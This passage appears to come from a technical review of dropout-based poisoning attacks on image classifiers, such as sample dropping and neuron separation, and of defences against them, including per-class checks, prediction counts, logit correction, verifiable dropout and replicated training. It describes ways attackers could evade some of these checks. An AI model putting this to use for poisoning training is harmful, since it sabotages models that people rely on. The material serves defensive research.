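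Changing a correct prediction to a wrong one lowers the recall of the image's true class and may lower the precision of the newly predicted class, so hard examples make both attacks easier. A recall attack should first succeed on images of the target class that the model is unsure about. A precision attack should first succeed on such images from other classes, some of which the model already misclassifies. Only the precision attack can use these existing errors, because a recall attack gains nothing from a target image that the model already misclassifies.

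The effect may be smaller than the comparison of extremes suggests. Some of the hardest images already had the label the attacker wanted, which would count as an automatic success. Xu and colleagues excluded such cases from a later analysis but don't mention doing so in this one. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between ease of classification and attack success was only −0.14 for the same attack and −0.51 for another.

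The pattern also did not hold on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In one test, the attack succeeded in 66% of attempts against the easiest images and only 25% against the hardest. Xu and colleagues think their measure of difficulty was unreliable here because the network had learned too little from the 500 training images per class. The evidence is therefore weakest for datasets with many classes, where existing errors are most common.

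*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs at least n clean examples to classify a test example correctly, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. Ignoring an unknown constant factor, the limit for a training set of 50,000 would be about 500 poisoned examples if n is 100, but only 50 if n is 1,000.

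The conjecture applies to each test example separately and describes the strongest possible attacker. Making a model miss half a class would require one set of poisoned data that works on many examples at once, so it may take far more poison than the conjecture implies for any one example.

### Class separation matters more than the error rate

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, studied why some datasets withstand poisoning. They used linear models, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, and added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean training data. They measured separation by taking the distance between the two class averages, in the direction the model uses to tell the classes apart, and dividing it by the spread within the classes. The separation figures below include only test examples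 that the clean model classified correctly.

| Dataset | Error before | Increase in error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes (Adult) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 |
| Enron spam, without the most doubtful messages | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 |

Class separation, together with how extreme the poisoned examples could be, predicted the damage much better than the error rate did. The census model made many errors but resisted the attack, while the spam filter made almost none before the attack and failed badly under it.

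Suya and colleagues came close to isolating difficulty in one test. They replaced up to 30% of the images of ones and sevens, removing those furthest from the boundary and adding copies of those nearest to it. The clean error rate stayed between 1.0% and 1.4%, but the error added by poisoning rose from 2.4 to 8.1 percentage points. In another test, they classified the same images of trucks and ships using features from better and better networks. Poisoning did less damage as the classes became more separated, with a correlation of −0.98.

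These experiments measured overall error, but the theory behind them also bears on single classes. Take again two equally common classes with bell-shaped distributions, now with averages a distance d apart and a spread of σ. If an attack moves the best boundary by s, the error rate becomes

½Φ((2s − d)/2σ) + ½Φ((−2s − d)/2σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-shaped variable falls below x. The first term is the error on the class that loses ground, and the second is the error on the class that gains it. Setting σ to 1 and d to 2 gives the earlier threshold example. The table adds an invented pair of classes that are further apart, and shows what it takes to lower the target's recall or precision by 15 points:

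| | Averages 2 apart | Averages 4 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Shift needed to lower recall | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| Accuracy cost | 2.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Shift needed to lower precision | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| Accuracy cost | 7.4 points | 8.2 points |

Both attacks need a stronger push when the classes are well separated, which agrees with what Yuan and colleagues say about MNIST. The recall attack needs a weaker push than the precision attack in both columns, and its advantage is larger on the harder data. With only two classes, as in the malware tests by Ramirez and colleagues, a precision attack has no existing errors to relabel. Harder data can therefore favour a precision attack only if the model also confuses the other classes with one another.

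Suya and colleagues also tried to extend their measures to neural networks. When they used similar small networks for both datasets, poisoning raised the error by 1.1 points on MNIST and 4.3 on CIFAR-10, as the separation measures predicted. The prediction failed when they compared a small MNIST network with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classes were better separated, but the error rose more, by 13.7 points against 9.6 for MNIST. The dropout experiments also used a different network for each dataset, so the difference in networks may have affected those results too.

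### An experiment that would settle the question

A fair test would use one network design, learning rate and number of epochs throughout, and train the separated neurons on the same number of images each time. It would then change one kind of difficulty at a time:

- To change the error rate, train on two sets of ten CIFAR-100 classes, one made up of classes that are easy to confuse and the other of very different ones. The class share is 10% in both.
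- To change the number of classes, compare sets of 10, 20 and 50 classes, chosen so that clean accuracy is about the same.
- To change how hard the target is to learn, keep the other classes fixed and replace its easiest training images with more doubtful ones, as Suya and colleagues did with digits.

In each setting, the experimenter would strengthen the recall attack until it halved the target class's recall, and the precision attack until it halved the class's precision. The results would include every run, not just the best of five, and the targets would include both easy and hard classes.

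Random variation between training runs would still hide a difference of a few tenths of a point. Neuron separation can avoid this problem because the ordinary neurons train with the separated ones switched off. The experimenter could test each finished model with the separated neurons off and then on, and record which images changed label and whether the model had classified them correctly before. This would measure the effect of the push without comparing two separately trained models.

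If the classifier's existing errors determine which attack is cheaper, the precision attack should become cheaper than the recall attack as clean accuracy falls. The switch should come at around 75% accuracy if the attack relabels images more or less at random. Adding classes while accuracy stays the same should make both attacks cheaper without changing which one is cheaper. If that does change at equal accuracy, the cause is more likely to be how the attack selects images or how much it disturbs similar classes.

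## Noticing and undoing each attack

A developer who measures a model's accuracy on a test set gets an estimate with a margin of error. For accuracy A on N images, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(A(1 − A)/N).

At 61% accuracy on 10,000 images, the margin of sampling error is 1.0 point. That alone would hide the precision attack on apples in CIFAR-100, which probably lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. A larger test set reduces the sampling error but not the variation between training runs without an attack.

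Sample dropping cost far more than the margin on CIFAR-10, which is 0.7 points, but barely more than the margin on CIFAR-100.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested an even narrower attack, which changes the predictions for ten chosen images. The attacker interfered with 100 of the 10,000 training steps for each image. All ten changes succeeded, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.14% to 93.06%. Checking each class separately wouldn't reveal that attack either, but it can reveal an attack on a whole class.

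### Checking each class

The margin of error for a single class is much wider because the class has fewer images. For a class with 100 test images and a recall of 80%, it is about 8 percentage points.

Testing many classes at once also produces false alarms. At the 95% level, an unattacked model with a hundred classes will fail about five of the tests. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. With a hundred classes, each test is allowed a 0.05% chance, so the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.48 and the margin for recall grows from 8 points to 14.

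The attack on apples moved both precision and recall by more than this, so a developer who looks for unexpected rises as well as falls could notice either change. Subtler attacks take far more data to detect. A developer testing a hundred classes needs about 30 images of a class to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in its recall from 80% to 40%. Detecting a fall to 70% takes about 390 images, and a fall to 75% takes about 1,500.

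Precision takes less work to check than recall once the model is in use. To estimate the precision of "apple", someone can look through a hundred images that the model classified as apples. To estimate recall, they have to find real apples, including those the model missed. If apples make up 1% of the images, finding a hundred by random sampling means labelling about 10,000 images.

Yuan and colleagues begin their paper with a fictional data scientist who finds a model's accuracy, precision and recall acceptable and deploys it, although it has been attacked. Given the CIFAR-100 results, this could easily happen if she looked only at averages over the hundred classes.

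She might also miss it in a full list of classes if she had no unattacked model for comparison, because a precision of 47% doesn't look strange in a model that is 61% accurate. The gap between the 47% precision and the 98% recall is more suspicious, because a class with low precision usually has low recall too.

### Counting predictions without labels

That gap also shows up in how often the model predicts the class. From the definitions of precision and recall,

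number of predictions = N × πR/P.

A precision attack usually raises the number of images the classifier assigns to the attacked class, and a recall attack usually lowers it. Counting these predictions requires no labels, so a developer can do it on any batch of images whose class mix is known. The counts below are estimates from the published precision and recall. The last column gives the standard deviation expected across random samples of 10,000 images.

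| Attack | Clean count | Attacked count | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision attack, MNIST | 990 | 1,020 | 30 |
| Precision attack, CIFAR-10 | 999 | 1,459 | 30 |
| Precision attack, CIFAR-100 | 98 | 208 | 10 |
| Sample dropping, MNIST | 990 | about 5 | 30 |
| Sample dropping, CIFAR-10 | 999 | 0 | 30 |
| Sample dropping, CIFAR-100 | 98 | 0 | 10 |

The count for apples rises by 11 standard deviations, although overall accuracy doesn't visibly change. Only the precision attack on MNIST stays within normal variation, and it does little damage.

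The check also works on most of the label-free attacks on CIFAR-10. With the correction for ten classes, the margin is about 84 predictions. Nine of the 12 runs moved the target's count by more than that, including the failed precision attack on deer, which lowered the number of "deer" predictions from 994 to 772. The other three runs lowered precision by only 3 to 5 points. In practice the margin should be somewhat wider, because clean models also predict some classes too often or too rarely. They predicted "horse" about 968 times on average and "frog" about 1,057 times, although the test set has 1,000 of each.

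The main limitation is that the developer must know the true class mix. Even without an attack, a model would label 208 images as apples if real apples made up 2.4% of the images instead of 1%. On live traffic, a change in the count could therefore mean that the traffic has changed, and someone has to label a sample to find out.

An attacker can also keep the count steady by lowering precision and recall together. If the model misses 40 of the 80 apples it used to recognise and labels 40 more non-apples as apples, both measures halve but the count is still 98.

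Counting how often a model predicts each class solves the problem of undefined precision. If a model never predicts a class, many programs store its precision for that class as NaN ("not a number"). Any test of whether NaN is below a threshold is false, so an alarm set to go off below 50% precision doesn't go off when the class disappears completely. A count of zero is easy to test for. If an unattacked model would predict a class 1% of the time, about 780 unlabelled images are enough to establish that the class is missing, even after correcting for testing a hundred classes.

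### Undoing a push on one class

The repair depends on whether the model can still recognise the target class. If an attacker has raised one output bias, the model can still do so, and the corresponding logit is too high by the same amount for every image. Subtracting that amount from the logit undoes the attack exactly.

The owner can estimate the constant from clean data. Let b be a correction added to the target's logit. The slope of the usual training loss with respect to b is the sum of pₜ − yₜ over the images, where pₜ is the model's probability for the target and yₜ is 1 for target images and 0 for others. The loss is lowest where this sum is zero, which means that

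average pₜ = π.

The fit therefore depends on how many images belong to the target class, not which ones. An owner who knows the class mix could in principle make this correction with unlabelled images. If the assumed mix is wrong, the correction will introduce a new bias.

Neuron separation is harder to cancel because its push varies from image to image, and a constant can remove only the average push. A partial repair still helps. In the earlier example with two bell-shaped classes, if an attack moved the boundary from 1.00 to 0.50, moving it back to 0.75 would recover about half of the lost precision and three quarters of the lost accuracy.

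The best evidence for this kind of repair comes from models that nobody attacked. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) examines models trained on many classes and then fine-tuned on only some of them. The fine-tuned models assigned most images of the absent classes to the classes used in fine-tuning. When they had to choose only among the absent classes, however, they did as well as before or better. They could still tell these classes apart, but the logits they gave them were too low. Adding one constant to all of those logits raised accuracy on the absent classes to about the level of the best existing method.

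That work also estimates the constant without any images of the absent classes, using two methods. The first measures the average gap between the logits of the absent classes and those of the later classes on the later training data, leaving out each image's correct class. The second splits the later classes into two groups, treats one as absent, and searches for the constant that balances accuracy between them.

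*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses a more flexible correction for a different bias, which appears when parts of an input are blanked out. It replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b has one entry per class. This could also correct changes to the other classes' logits, but a hundred classes would require fitting 10,100 numbers, which would probably take much more clean data than fitting a single constant. Neither work tests an attacked model, so their relevance to neuron separation is an inference.

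Switching off the separated neurons might work better than correcting the logits, because the rest of the network trained without them. The owner would first have to find them. They received almost no training, so their incoming weights should still be close to their starting values, and an owner who had saved those values could look for neurons whose weights hardly changed. A short period of training with ordinary dropout might also help, since it would let the separated neurons learn from every class. Yuan and colleagues tested none of these repairs.

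### Restoring a class that the model never learned

Adding a constant to the target class's logit is unlikely to repair sample dropping. The classes missing in the fine-tuning work had been part of the original training, whereas sample dropping removes the target class's examples from the start. If the model's logit for "apple" carried no information about apples, and it were raised until the model labelled 100 images as apples, only about one of those images would show an apple.

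The earlier layers may still be useful, because they learned shapes and textures from the other classes. An owner could try retraining the last layers on clean images of the missing class before retraining the whole model. In the federated learning experiments, the model recovered once the malicious participants stopped, which suggests that a model can relearn a class quickly. But that model had learned from honest examples of the class throughout, so the result may not apply to a model that has seen none.

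Attacks through stored weights are the easiest to undo, because the owner can reload a clean copy. The owner can detect any flipped bit by recording a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, before an attack and later checking the weights in memory against it. If the attacker changes only the inputs, the model needs no repair.

### Checking the source of the random numbers

Preventing tampering is better than repairing a model afterwards. Yuan and colleagues suggest generating dropout's random numbers inside a secure enclave, a part of the processor that the machine's operator can't alter. The enclave signs the numbers, and the training program checks the signature before using them. Another option is a verifiable random function, which produces each number together with a proof that it came from the agreed calculation. Both methods establish where the numbers came from, but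 not that the dropout layer used them.

RNGGuard, which Prabhu and colleagues published in February 2026, has the same gap. The tool scans a machine learning library for functions that depend on random numbers. While the program runs, it replaces the basic random functions with versions that use a secure starting value. In a slower "dynamic" mode, it also checks samples of 100 numbers for whether they follow the expected distribution.

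One epoch of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 seconds in the basic mode and 132 seconds in the dynamic mode. The dynamic mode warns when a result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so about one test in a hundred will trigger a warning even when there is no attack.

In their only test of RNGGuard against tampering, Prabhu and colleagues altered the function that sets a network's initial weights so that it used the wrong distribution. RNGGuard detected the change because the altered function didn't call the right random function and its output failed the statistical test. Prabhu and colleagues cite the dropout attacks but did not test RNGGuard against them.

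RNGGuard would probably miss a dropout layer that draws properly random numbers and ignores them, because the numbers would pass every test. The tool's list of protected PyTorch functions also includes neither a dropout function nor the function that draws the yes-or-no values dropout needs. Sample dropping and neuron separation wouldn't have to draw random numbers they don't use, since both fill the rest of their quota with ordinary random dropout.

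### Proving that dropout used them

Lee, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Dropout*, address this gap directly, with the dropout attacks as their main example. Their method works as follows:

1. The trainer combines the model's name, the training step, the batch, the layer and a fresh number from the auditor, then signs the result.
2. The signature determines a seed, and the seed determines which neurons dropout switches off.
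3. The trainer produces a cryptographic proof that the layer applied exactly this pattern to its inputs. The proof doesn't reveal the inputs.

The auditor's checks correctly failed whenever Lee and colleagues replaced the seed, claimed a different dropout rate or altered the layer's values. But producing a proof took tens of seconds for a layer with about 2,000 values. Even at ten seconds per step, proving one layer would add nearly 12 hours to the 12 epochs of CIFAR-10 training. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest proving only a random selection of steps.

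Checking a small random selection of batches should be enough to detect the attacks described here, because they interfere with so many steps. A random batch of 128 CIFAR-100 images has a 72% chance of containing at least one apple, so checking five batches would almost certainly reveal sample dropping. Neuron separation switches off the same neurons in nearly every batch. A small selection could easily miss an attack confined to a single batch.

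A less demanding check may also work, although this is an inference and has not been tested. A customer could record which neurons were off in a few random batches and see whether the zeros form rows or columns. With unmodified dropout at a rate of 0.5, a given neuron would be off for all 128 images in a batch about once in 10³⁸ batches. Recording every batch might be impractical, but the record for one batch takes only 64 kilobytes for a layer of 4,096 neurons. It would have to come from outside the dropout component, for example from a log of the layer's inputs and outputs.

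### Repeating part of the training elsewhere

A customer can also check the training without inspecting dropout, by having someone else repeat part of it. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) divide training into short stretches and send some of them to several cloud providers, who all start from the same weights. The customer compares how the resulting models behave on a set of reference images. Models trained honestly should behave alike, so a tampered one should stand out.

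In 15 experiments with 16 servers each, half of them malicious, the method classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly. It needs about six honest servers to work reliably, and it assumes that the malicious ones don't cooperate. If the customer repeats m stretches of k steps out of T steps in total, the chance of catching a change to a single step is

m × k/T.

In a CIFAR-10 run of 90,000 steps, repeating one stretch of 2,000 steps on 11 extra servers adds 24% to the computation. That stretch has only a 2.2% chance of including the tampered step if an attacker changes just one, but it would always include part of an attack that runs throughout training.

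Jia and colleagues tested only backdoors. Sample dropping on CIFAR-10 changes the predictions for a tenth of all images, so the comparison would probably reveal it. An attack on one class of a hundred-class classifier might go unnoticed, especially if the reference images include few or none from that class.

Su and colleagues make a stricter comparison. The customer fixes every random seed in advance, and a group of verifiers repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training with the same seeds. They then compare gradients, allowing for small differences caused by different types of hardware. With five verifiers repeating 5% of the training, this added 14.3% to the computation.

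None of their tests involved dropout, but one was similar to sample dropping. The provider left out a tenth of each batch, and the method detected every instance. For the image classifier, the gradient differences averaged more than a thousand times the permitted limit.

They also tested an attacker who knew the rules and pushed a language model towards chosen wrong predictions as hard as each check allowed. The attack succeeded 86% of the time with no check, 64% of the time under their version of Jia and colleagues' check, and never under their own check.

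Repetition can fail to reveal the attack if the attacker has tampered with a software library. A customer who sends the same software to every provider also sends the malicious dropout component, so the same attack would affect every copy and their results could match. At least one verifier therefore has to use a dropout implementation from an independent source.
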